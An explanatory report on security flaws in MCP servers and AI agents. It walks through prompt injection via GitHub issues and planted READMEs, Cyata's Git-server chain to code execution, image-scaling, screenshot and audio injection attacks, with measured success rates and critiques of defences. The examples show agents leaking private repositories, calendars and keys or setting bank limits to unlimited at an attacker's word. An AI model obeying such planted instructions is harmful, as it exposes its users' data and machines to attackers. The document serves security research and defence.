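1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

For ten servers this comes to 75%, which is well above 61% but below 92%. The result can't be higher on these figures, because a quarter of random sets of ten would contain no server that takes untrusted input.

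*MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news summary of the research, says that Yosef did not disclose his formula. However, the published numbers fit a simple explanation. Suppose that Pynt's three percentages are separate groups, so that 13% of servers have only untrusted input, 72% have only a sensitive capability, 9% have both and the remaining 6% have neither. The formula becomes 1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ, and it reproduces every figure:

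| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Combinations, with the 9% inside the other groups | Combinations, with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% | 92% |

This is probably how Pynt got its numbers. But its press release describes the 13% as all the servers that accept untrusted input, which would have to include the 9% with both properties. Either that description is wrong and 22% of servers accept untrusted input, or Pynt counted the 9% twice and the figure for ten servers should be about 75%.

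Even if 92% is correct, it is only the chance that a random set of ten servers contains a risky combination, not the chance that somebody will attack it or that an attack would work. An attack works only if the attacker gets text in front of the agent, the model obeys it, and the user allows the calls. In Zhao and colleagues' trials, all the tools were in place and approval was automatic, but the success rate still ranged from 0% to 75% depending on the model. Pynt's definition also doesn't require a way to send data out, so some of its high-risk sets could not leak anything.

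Real users don't pick servers at random either. A developer who connects GitHub, email and a web browser has a risky combination after the first server. The chance of a risky combination is close to 100% for such users, so a percentage based on the number of servers is of little use to them.

Dhamsania (2026) writes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 measured a 78.3% attack success rate with five servers. The article links to another company's blog instead of the original test, and readers can't conclude much from the figure without knowing how the test was designed.

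### Limiting what the agent can reach

The simplest remedy for the GitHub attack is to limit what the token, the credential that the server uses to act for the user, can access. A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub lets users create tokens that work for only one repository. If the token had worked only for the Pac-Man game's repository, the agent's attempt to read a private repository would have failed, whatever the model did.

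A narrow GitHub token prevents the agent from doing legitimate work across repositories. A developer might want it to change a public library and then update the private application that uses the library. That developer needs a broader token or has to switch tokens partway through, and people who find switching tedious are likely to create one token for everything. A narrow token also doesn't protect files the agent can reach through other servers.

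Invariant Labs proposes a basic data-flow rule that allows one repository per session. A program between the agent and the server records the first repository the agent uses and blocks calls to any other. The user can keep a broad token and still work on any project, one per session. In the demonstration, the rule would have let the agent open the Pac-Man issues but then stopped it from reading the private files.

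The rule still prevents the library update, unless the developer starts a new session and explains the task again. It also blocks harmless work, such as comparing two public projects. And it has to cover every relevant tool. A search across all of a user's repositories doesn't name a specific repository, so a rule that only compares repository names might not block it.

GitHub has added its own protections, which mostly limit how an agent can send data out or its exposure to untrusted content. Users can run GitHub's server in read-only mode or turn on only the tools they need. Without a tool that writes to GitHub, the agent couldn't have opened the pull request, but it also couldn't have fixed a bug.

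GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode to reduce agents' exposure to untrusted content. In public repositories, it hides text from the agent if the person who wrote it doesn't have permission to change the code. This would have hidden the attacker's issue, but also every bug report from an ordinary user, and those reports are one of the main reasons to have an agent read a public project's issues.

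Lockdown mode can also hide more than intended. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested it on a project the tester didn't belong to, and the server refused to return even an issue whose author probably had permission to change the code. The tester's account apparently couldn't look up the author's permissions, so the check failed with an error. Refusing is the safe response, but it makes the mode impractical for reading other people's projects. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* also describes a security flaw in the mode, in which shared servers used the first user's credentials for every user's lockdown checks.

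GitHub's server also removes invisible characters and other hidden text by default. This helps against instructions that a human reader can't see, but Invariant Labs' attack succeeded with an issue written in plain English.

The last protection is a scan of outgoing data. Since August 2025, GitHub (2025) has scanned what agents send to public repositories through its remote server and blocked calls that contain passwords or keys. A scanner can recognise many keys by their format, but a salary or a plan to move abroad has no such format, so the scanner would have let the pull request through. In the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent that Techzine describes, even stolen credentials got past the secret scanner because the agent had encoded them before publishing them.

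## How flaws in the official Git server combined into code execution

Limiting what an agent can reach protects the user only if the server enforces the limit. The official MCP server for Git, `mcp-server-git`, works with repositories on the user's own computer, whereas GitHub's server works with repositories online. The Git server let users restrict it to one repository but did not enforce the restriction. The security company Cyata found this flaw and two others in 2025. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes all three and explains how an attacker could combine the Git server with a second official server to run a program on the user's machine.

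### The three flaws

A user could start the Git server with the path of the one repository it was allowed to use. But every tool call also contained a path chosen by the model, and the server never checked that it matched the allowed one (CVE-2025-68145). The agent could therefore work with any repository the server process could open.

The server also had a tool that could create a repository in any folder (CVE-2025-68143). Git tools can't normally read a folder of private login keys because it isn't a repository. Once the agent had turned the folder into a repository, the server's other tools could load its contents into the model's context.

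The third flaw (CVE-2025-68144) was in a tool that compares versions of a project. The tool was meant to receive the name of a version, but it passed any text to the Git program without checking it, and Git treats text that starts with a dash as an option. One of Git's options saves the comparison to a file. An attacker could use it to overwrite any file the server could write to, usually leaving it empty. The tool for switching between versions also passed its arguments to Git unchecked, according to GitHub's advisory on the flaw (2025).

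The Git server runs over stdio, so attackers can't call its tools directly and have to get the agent to read their text instead. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to explain an unfamiliar project, and the project's README, its introductory file, contains an instruction for AI assistants to first check the history of another folder, the one that holds the developer's login keys. If the model obeys, it puts that folder's path into an ordinary Git call.

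At this point the keys are in the model's context, but the attacker doesn't have them. The model would need another tool to send them to the attacker, as in the attack through a public GitHub issue. Cyata doesn't report how often a model followed the instructions in a planted document.

### What the Filesystem server added

The Git server could read and delete files, but to run code, Cyata also needed a way to write them. The official Filesystem server can write files but has no tool for running them. Together, the two servers could write files and run them, using a Git feature called a filter.

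A filter is a program that Git runs on a file when somebody stages it, which means marking it for inclusion in the next saved version. The setting that defines a filter is ordinary text in the repository's folder, so any tool that can write there can change it. The attack works like this:

1. The agent reads the planted document.
2. It uses the Git server to turn a folder into a repository, choosing one that the Filesystem server can write to.
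3. It uses the Filesystem server to write a script, the settings that make the script a filter, and a file for the filter to process.
4. It asks the Git server to stage that file.
5. Git runs the script with the Git server's privileges, which are often the user's own.

Cyata's researchers first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments. Hooks didn't work because they need permission to run as programs, which the Filesystem server doesn't set, but a filter doesn't need that permission. A reviewer who considered only hooks would have wrongly concluded that the two servers were safe together.

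The attack didn't require the Filesystem server either, because many coding assistants can write files themselves. Cyata notes that most set-ups at the time had either this ability or the server. Some of these routes are now more restricted.

The published chain relies on the repository-creation tool and doesn't use the argument flaw. If the user has set a limit that excludes the new repository, the chain also relies on the server's failure to enforce that limit.

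Severity scores don't capture this kind of combination, because each score rates one flaw in one server. The Hacker News (2026) lists the argument flaw at 8.1 out of 10 and the path flaw at 7.1 under version 3 of the standard scoring system, but only 6.4 and 6.3 under version 4. Techzine reports that the flaws would have interested attackers much less individually. A company that uses scores to decide what to patch has no score for the risk of running the two servers together.

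### When Anthropic learned of the flaws and fixed them

Accounts of the dates differ, partly because Cyata sent two reports and the maintainers fixed the flaws in two stages. The first report, sent on 24 June 2025, covered the ignored path and how files could be read through newly created repositories. Anthropic marked it "informative" the next day and did not accept it. The second, sent on 6 July, added the argument flaw and code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September, the September date in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*.

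The first report already described the two flaws that the chain depends on. Anthropic may have underrated them because, in the Git server alone, they only put private files into the model's context.

The maintainers removed the repository-creation tool in version 2025.9.25, according to GitHub's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025). They fixed the other two flaws in version 2025.12.18. GitHub published the advisories for all three flaws on 17 December. If the first version number is also its release date, users had no advisory explaining that fix for almost three months.

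Some accounts give 2025.12.17 as the second fixed version. This number comes from the CVE record, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) includes the record's advice to upgrade to that version "upon release". The number was probably a guess made before the release. Versions 2025.12.18 and later contain all three fixes.

### Why a server shouldn't trust the model's arguments

A Git program can reasonably assume that a person who types a path wants to use that folder, but with an MCP server, the model chooses the path after reading text from many authors. The server should therefore treat the path like text a stranger typed into a web form. The Git server had one path from the user and another from the model, and it used the model's.

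A server can't base its checks on which other servers are connected, because it has no access to that information. The Filesystem server was working correctly when it wrote a text file in a folder it was allowed to use. The text became dangerous only because Git would later read it as a setting.

### The dispute over launching local servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that MCP's official libraries have a similar flaw. When an application gives the library a launch command for a stdio server, the library will run any command, including one that doesn't start an MCP server. The application then gets an error message, but only after the command has run.

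This is dangerous when an application lets outsiders supply the command, as Flowise and LiteLLM did. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the problem an architectural decision rather than a coding error, because the libraries work this way in every supported programming language.

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a statement to OX in which the company said this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change".

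That reply fits only some of the attacks. A planted instruction can make a coding assistant add a malicious launch command to the file that lists its MCP servers, but most assistants ask the user first. The exception was Windsurf, which made the change and ran the command without asking (CVE-2026-30615). OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* adds that users of the other assistants may approve the change without knowing what it contains. In a web application, the attacker can enter the launch command directly, so there may be no file change to approve.

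VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* gives a stronger version of Anthropic's case. On this view, stdio exists to launch programs on the user's machine, and anyone who can edit the list of servers is already trusted to run commands there. Restricting the protocol would either break this function or lead attackers to hide the harmful part inside the program the library launches. LangChain and Microsoft also told OX that the behaviour was by design. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) summarises their shared argument that a universal standard should be flexible and not limit what developers can run.

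This is convincing for a desktop application whose users choose their own servers, but much less so for a website, where the person filling in the form may have no right to run anything on the company's machine.

OX answered that "developers are not security engineers", and that thousands of them can't be expected to discover the danger separately. It suggested that the libraries limit users to launch commands the developer had written in advance. It also suggested requiring developers to turn on a clearly labelled unsafe mode before the library would run arbitrary commands. The label wouldn't stop an attack, but it might make a developer reconsider connecting a web form to the launch command.

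The first change would do more, but the list has to specify complete commands. Flowise permitted only certain programs, and OX Security still got around this in one step because one of those programs can run another command passed to it as an argument. Flowise checked the program's name but did not check its arguments thoroughly enough, much as the Git server failed to check what it passed to Git.

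Nine days after OX first contacted it, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio, according to VentureBeat. Even if the library's behaviour is not itself a bug, a safer default seems worthwhile because so many products made the same mistake.

### How many servers were at risk

OX's figures range from confirmed flaws to a rough estimate:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
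| 12 | Products with a CVE in OX's advisory |
| 6 | Live services on which OX ran commands |
| More than 7,000 | Publicly accessible servers that OX found |
| Up to 200,000 | OX's estimate of all vulnerable installations |

The first two rows are good evidence that the mistake is common and exploitable. OX's main post lists ten CVEs and gives two products the same number in error. None of the twelve CVEs is for MCP itself, because Anthropic rejected that report.

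VentureBeat describes the 7,000 as servers on public addresses with stdio active. An attacker also needs a way to set the launch command, so not every one of these servers is necessarily exploitable. The 200,000 figure is an extrapolation from the 7,000, so OX never observed most of the installations in its headline.

The list of CVEs also leaves out some serious cases. OX Security's advisory listed no CVE for LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, although LangFlow gave any visitor a session token that let them add a stdio server. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet.

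### Code execution without a deceived model

OX Security lists CVE-2025-49596, an earlier flaw in MCP Inspector, as another example of the launch problem. Inspector is the official tool for testing MCP servers. Part of it runs on the developer's computer and launches stdio servers on request, and the vulnerable versions didn't check who had sent the request. A malicious web page in the developer's browser could send a request that made Inspector run the attacker's command. Limiting Inspector to connections from the developer's own machine wouldn't have prevented this, because the browser runs there too.

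The attack on Inspector involves no model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it. Inspector needed to authenticate requests, but authentication would not have protected the Git server, because the malicious calls came from the developer's own application, which would have passed any check.

Most of the flaws in OX's advisory resemble Inspector's more than the Git server's. For example, if someone running GPT Researcher locally opened an attacker's web page, the page could run commands on their machine (CVE-2025-65720). The advisory's group of prompt injection attacks includes only one CVE, which is for Windsurf.

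### Which fixes would break the chain

The Git server now checks its arguments. According to GitHub's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), it follows any links in the permitted and requested paths to find where they lead, and refuses the call if the requested path is outside the permitted one. To fix the argument flaw, the server now rejects text that starts with a dash and checks that any other text names a real version. These checks work even if an attacker has fooled the model.

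But they have to cover every argument. After the December fixes, the tool for staging files still accepted paths that led outside the repository. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) explains that an agent could have staged a private file this way and later published it with the rest of the project. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.1.14. Other developers can repeat the original mistake. OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) records almost the same dash flaw in a different Git server, nine months after the official one was fixed.

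Removing a tool is more reliable, because no check remains for a developer to get wrong. The maintainers could remove the repository-creation tool without losing much, since they intended the server only for existing repositories. Users can often turn off unneeded tools in the host, too.

However, the removal may not have closed the route to code execution. If the Filesystem server can change the settings of a repository that the Git server is allowed to use, the attacker doesn't need to create one. The remaining calls would use only permitted paths, so the new checks wouldn't block them. Cyata doesn't report testing this version of the attack, but the advisories describe no change to how the server handles filters.

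Sandboxing could limit the damage. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68143* recommends using operating system controls, a container or a separate user account to restrict which files the server process can reach. This also protects against undiscovered flaws. The sandbox has to contain the Git server, because Git runs the script. If the sandbox contained only the Filesystem server, that server could still write the script to a permitted folder, and Git would then run it outside the sandbox.

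A sandboxed Git server still needs the project's files, and it needs credentials and a network connection to publish changes. A malicious script would have access to all of these. OX Security notes that attackers can also use a sandbox's computing power to mine cryptocurrency or relay their traffic. A sandbox therefore works best when it contains one project and no credentials, and the user publishes changes separately.

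Cyata recommends reviewing which servers run together. Ten servers make 45 pairs, so reviewers need a simpler method than testing every pair. They could list the files each server can write and check whether any other server treats those files as settings or instructions. For the Git and Filesystem servers, those files are in the folder where Git keeps a repository's settings. Few ordinary tasks require writing to that folder, so a host could block agents from doing it. The block would also have to cover the coding assistant's built-in file editor, which a review of MCP servers alone would miss.

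## Instructions hidden in images

The planted instructions in the GitHub and Git attacks were ordinary text, which a person could have read and a filter could have searched. An attacker can also put instructions in an image. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this with an image that looked harmless to the user because the instructions became readable only after the application shrank the image.

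### How a picture leaked a calendar

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line. The researchers connected it to an MCP server from Zapier, a company that lets programs act on a user's accounts with other services. The attack worked like this:

1. The user uploaded an image that looked harmless.
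2. The software around the model shrank the image, which made the hidden instructions readable.
3. The model followed them and called Zapier's tools.
4. The tools sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

The leak depended on the default configuration for Zapier's server, which set `trust=True` in Gemini CLI's settings and so let every call to that server run without confirmation. With confirmation on, the user would have had a good chance of noticing that an uploaded picture had led to a request to email their calendar to a stranger.

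Trail of Bits also got the scaling attack to work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website, Gemini's programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's agent. The researchers describe stealing data only through Gemini CLI, and they give no success rates. They believe the weakness is much more widespread, but five of the six systems, counting Gemini CLI, are Google products, so the tests don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's products had it too.

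### Why the person and the model see different pictures

Applications often shrink large images before passing them to a model, to save computation or to meet a size limit. Suppose an application reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height, so that every block of 4 by 4 pixels becomes one pixel. The simplest method keeps one of the 16 pixels in each block. An attacker who knows which one it keeps can set the colour of every pixel in the smaller image by changing only 1 in 16 pixels of the original.

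Take a block in a dark part of a photo, where every pixel has a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The attacker raises the pixel that the method will keep to 240:

| Shrinking method | Result before the change | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one pixel | 20 | 240 |
| Average all 16 | 20 | 34 |

The attacker makes this change throughout the dark area, except in the blocks that form the letters. The small image then has dark letters on a bright background. A person looking at the full-size image from a normal distance sees something closer to the average, which is a dark patch with very faint differences in brightness.

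Many applications use more elaborate methods. Bicubic interpolation, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some of them much more weight than others, so Trail of Bits changed the pixels with the most weight. Programs implement the same method differently, so the researchers first sent test images to each system to work out which version it used. They didn't need access to the model.

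The trick works because the interface doesn't show the user the small image. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version, and Gemini CLI had no preview.

### Hidden text that survives averaging

Averaging all the pixels would defeat the attack in the toy example, but not every attack that relies on shrinking the image. An attacker can build letters out of broad light and dark areas and blend them into a busy scene, such as dense leaves or woven cloth. At full size, the fine texture distracts from the letters, but averaging removes the texture and leaves them visible.

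Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to make 300 pictures of this kind, each 512 pixels wide. They asked four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash) to describe each picture and any text in it. An attack succeeded if the model missed the hidden text at full size but reported it in a smaller copy. The average success rate fell quickly as the smaller copy got larger:

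| Width of the smaller copy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The researchers chose an image width of 64 pixels, about the size of an icon, as a stress test. They don't claim that real applications shrink images that much, so the 58.75% is a poor guide to the risk for a typical user.

The test also measured only whether the models could read the text, and with these pictures, reading an instruction seldom led an agent to obey it. When the researchers put the same pictures on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs but took a relevant harmful action in 4.00%, compared with 2.33% for the baseline. If they ran each picture once, those last two rates equal 12 runs and 7 runs. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 3.67% and 1.67%.

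Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report much more success with software that adjusts an image in response to the model's answers. But they tested only 20 images on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they report a success rate of 84.5% in the abstract and 87% to 91% in the results. This is weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere.

### Three ways to put an instruction in a picture

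An attacker can write text that anyone can read, write text that people can barely see, or change pixels in a way that affects the model without forming any words. Attacks that rely on shrinking are a variation on barely visible text, but they depend on different knowledge:

| What the image contains | What the attacker needs to know | Does it work on other models? | Does it survive compression? |
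|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Nothing about the model | Often, since most models that accept images can read | Yes, as long as people can still read it |
| Barely visible text | Roughly how faint the text can be before the model misses it | Probably, but models differ in what they can make out | Less reliably, because compression discards faint detail |
| Text revealed by shrinking | How the application shrinks images | Probably, if the other application shrinks images in the same way | Broad patterns do, but changes to single pixels are more fragile |
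| Pixel changes optimised against a model | Usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Uncertain | Probably only if the attacker has allowed for it |

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported the attack in October 2025. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask a question about it. The researchers wrote barely visible instructions on a page in light blue on yellow. When the user took a screenshot, the agent treated the text as commands.

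Brave suspects that a separate text recognition program extracted the words, but couldn't check because Comet's code isn't public. If such a program passes its output to the model as plain text, a defence that checks only that text can't detect that a person could hardly see the words in the image. Chaikin and Sahib give no success rate.

The same approach works on photographs. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang, 2026) placed text in suitable regions of ordinary photos and adjusted its size and colour to blend in. The best version succeeded up to 64% of the time while staying within the paper's visibility limits. However, it was tested on GPT-4-turbo, which was already an old model in 2026.

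The technique of hiding instructions in pixel changes that form no words comes from research on fooling image classifiers. The attacker starts with a normal picture and a desired output, calculates which tiny changes to the picture would make the model more likely to produce that output, applies them, and repeats the process many times. *Abusing images and sounds for indirect instruction injection in multi-modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan and others, 2023) was an early paper on using images to give multimodal models hidden instructions, and it also covered audio.

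### Agents that work from screenshots

A computer-use agent receives screenshots and responds with mouse clicks and typing, so every advertisement, chat message and pop-up on the screen is part of its context. An attacker may not need to hide the instructions, because people often use these agents to avoid watching the screen themselves.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against malicious instructions in plain view. Its 306 test cases used imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email program. The user gave the agent a harmless task, but a pop-up, message or email on the page contained instructions to do something else, such as finding a file of bank details and copying them into a form. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had completed the attacker's task, and their verdicts matched human judgements 95% of the time.

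These are the success rates for some of the eight agents, all of which ran on models from 2024 or 2025:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
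| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The browser-use agents could also read the page's underlying code, which contained the same instructions as text, so their rates don't measure attacks through images alone. The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from different test cases, and Anthropic's computer-use software had extra protection against prompt injection, so the gap between the two rows doesn't show that screenshots are safer than code.

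The user's request strongly affected how often the agent attempted the attacker's task. On the email platform, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when asked for a summary.

#### Attacks on the pixels of a web page

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) tested optimised pixel changes on agents that work from screenshots. The attacker controls a web page and has the weights of the agent's model. The attacker tries to make the agent perform one chosen action, usually a click at a particular point on the screen, and can change each colour value in the page by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

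The colours in a screenshot differ slightly from those the page specifies, because the computer adjusts them to suit the monitor. Earlier work had ignored this difference. When the researchers optimised changes for the screenshot and then put them in the page, the attack never worked. After they trained a small neural network to imitate the adjustment and accounted for it when calculating the changes, the success rate rose to between 96.3% and 97.5% on five open models. Pop-ups with written instructions, tested for comparison, reached at most 34.5%.

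A small, unexpected change to the colours can make this kind of attack fail, but an attacker who knows about the change can often compensate for it. The attack was much less sensitive to what the user typed. On one set of pages, rewording the user's request lowered the success rate only from 98.8% to 95.7%.

These high rates apply to an attacker who has the model's weights and controls the web page. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the changes also work on closed models, whose weights an outsider doesn't have, and they acknowledge that an attacker is unlikely to control a page on a site like Amazon. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker controls only an image in a limited region of a trusted page, such as an advertisement.

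A successful attack in *EnvInjection* also produces only one action, and turning that into real damage is harder. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed optimised patches to open computer-use agents and followed each attack from the screenshot to its effect on the computer. Across 600 cases, the end-to-end success rate was 20.3%, compared with 84.5% on their most lenient measure.

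### Ordinary-looking pop-ups

Experiments from late 2026 suggest that an attacker can also fool a screenshot agent with a readable message that doesn't look like an attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used pop-ups that resembled familiar notices, such as a notice that the user's session had expired and they had to sign in again. The button led to an attacker's page or downloaded a file. Its destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

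Without a defence, agents running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B completed the attacker's goal in 92.0% of runs when they had only screenshots, and in 89.3% when they also had a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker's goal was to get the agent to type into a fake sign-in form, grant a permission or download a file. Many people would also be tricked into these actions, so the rates partly measure how well the agents recognise ordinary phishing.

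The researchers then tested ten defences for screenshot-only agents and eleven for the others. A language model rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average for both kinds of agent. This figure makes the rewriting look more important than it was, because most of the defences had barely reduced the success of the original pop-ups. The difference is clearest for the defences that had initially helped:

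| Defence (screenshot-only agents) | Original pop-ups | Rewritten pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested |
| SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Example conversations in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Pop-ups that had worked on one model succeeded, without further changes, between 83.9% and 94.7% of the time on two other open models, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. An attacker could therefore develop a pop-up against a free model and use it against agents they have never tested.

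None of these experiments included the newest commercial models, so it is unclear whether the newest Claude models, which resist poisoned tool descriptions, would also resist a believable sign-in notice in a screenshot.

### Showing users what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the exact image the model will receive, even in command-line tools. With a preview, the user in the calendar attack would have seen the instructions before sending the picture.

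A preview is little help with the other kinds of image. Faint text is just as faint in the preview, and optimised pixel changes contain nothing to read. The preview does show readable text, but the user has to look at it. A computer-use agent may take dozens of screenshots during a task, and checking each one could take the user as much effort as doing the task.

### Avoiding or checking the shrinking

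Trail of Bits' preferred solution is for applications to refuse images above a certain size instead of shrinking them. This stops attacks that depend on shrinking, but not others. Users would have to resize large photos themselves, and the developer would have to make sure that no other software between the application and the model shrinks the image. Switching to a different shrinking method is less reliable, since attackers can adapt to the new one.

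Altering the image first doesn't necessarily help either. Zhao, Ji and colleagues tried averaging, blurring, JPEG compression and other changes on 100 of their pictures. The attack still succeeded 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 68% without any defence, because the broad shapes of the letters survived every change.

The paper's own detector, ScaleGuard, did better. It compares the text a model finds in the full-size image with the text it finds in nine smaller copies, and rejects the image if words consistently appear only in the copies. ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker had trained on images that got past the detector, ScaleGuard still reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of 110 harmless images, but it has to examine every image ten times. It also ignores text that is readable at full size, so it would let an ordinary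 malicious pop-up through.

### Recognising and filtering text

An application can run text recognition on an image and search the result for suspicious instructions. It should scan the version that the model receives, because some text appears only after the image is shrunk. Text recognition does not detect optimised pixel changes, and it catches faint text only if it can read such text at least as well as the model can.

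Even a filter that recognizes every word in an image misses malicious text that sounds innocent. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for agents that work only from screenshots, combines text recognition with measurements of the image's visual complexity. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all its alarms on their pop-ups came from the complexity check. Its initial success is therefore little evidence of how well text filtering would work, and the attackers could evade the detector by changing the page's appearance.

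The researchers also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. It then stopped all the original attacks, but it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot-only agents and 76.7% for the other agents. A detector that flags most pop-ups would make an agent hard to use on many websites. A malicious sign-in notice can have the same wording as a real one, so a filter that checks only the words cannot tell them apart.

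### Confirming sensitive calls

Trail of Bits says the most important defence is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. Unlike the other defences, it doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the instructions, because it applies to the resulting call. It suits an agent like the one in the calendar attack, which made a few calls with obvious consequences.

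Asking the user for confirmation works less well for an agent that clicks on things. *EnvInjection* needs only one click, and clicking "Continue" is not obviously sensitive. The user will probably stop reading the requests if the application asks about every click, but to ask only about dangerous clicks, it has to identify them. The screenshot doesn't show where a button leads when the destination is hidden in the page's code. A browser can look up the destination, though, and could ask for confirmation when a click would download a file or take the agent to an unfamiliar site. The request should show the actual address or file name, since the attacker writes the button's label.

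## Instructions hidden in sound

A microphone picks up other people and loudspeakers in the room as well as the user, so an agent that takes spoken requests can receive an attacker's instruction in the same few seconds of audio as the user's own. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on 11 models that process audio. The most vulnerable, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, followed the attacker's instruction 69.10% of the time on average.

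### A second voice over the user's

The attacker plays a sound while the user is talking to the agent, and the microphone records the sum of the two:

*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

Here *x* is the user's speech, *a* is the attacker's sound and *t* is time. The agent receives only *y*, with nothing to show which part came from whom. The attack works if the model can make out words in *a* that the people nearby can't hear or can't understand.

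The attacker needs a loudspeaker within range during the conversation, but no access to the phone, the model or its system prompt. The timing doesn't have to be exact. The user's voice may drown out the hidden one, so the researchers made the hidden speech stronger and compressed it to fit the conversation. The model is also already processing the user's request, so the researchers began each hidden instruction with a short phrase that sounded like a change of task. Of the six phrases they tried, one saying that the previous task was finished worked best (60.79%), and one imitating the model's reasoning worked worst (19.72%).

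Liu and colleagues used ten methods of hiding the speech, in three groups. Averaging their results over the methods in each group and all 11 models gives:

| Group | What people nearby hear | Methods | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | Little or nothing | 2 | 76% |
| Hard to understand | Distorted sounds, noise or whispering | 5 | 34% |
| Heard but not understood | Very fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language | 3 | 57% |

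Results vary most in the second group, from 75.50% for speech broken into pulses to 5.77% for whispers. A distortion that hides a sentence from people may also hide it from the model. In the third group, the attacker instead relies on languages that the model can process but the user doesn't understand.

### What the models did

The researchers wrote 200 pairs of harmless requests and malicious instructions for eight scenarios, such as banking and smart homes, and used synthetic voices to turn them into 2,160 attack samples. This test set, AudioAgentSecurity, runs in a sandbox that gives the model more than 50 simulated tools and records which ones it calls. In one run, the user asked the agent to pay the water bill while the hidden voice told it to accept all transfer requests. The agent called a banking tool and set the transaction limit to "unlimited".

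These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Attack success rate | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 69.10% | 93.00% | 41.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.70% | 82.00% | 36.80% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 56.40% | 79.50% | 26.40% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 49.60% | 83.00% | 29.30% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.10% | 93.50% | 34.60% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 32.85% | 61.50% | 16.85% |
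| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.95% | 42.00% | 10.10% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that models that process audio better are also better at picking up the attacker's speech. Flash-Lite fits this explanation because it resisted most attacks but also failed at most ordinary requests. But capability can't fully explain the results, since Qwen3-Omni-Flash handled ordinary requests as well as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and followed far fewer malicious ones.

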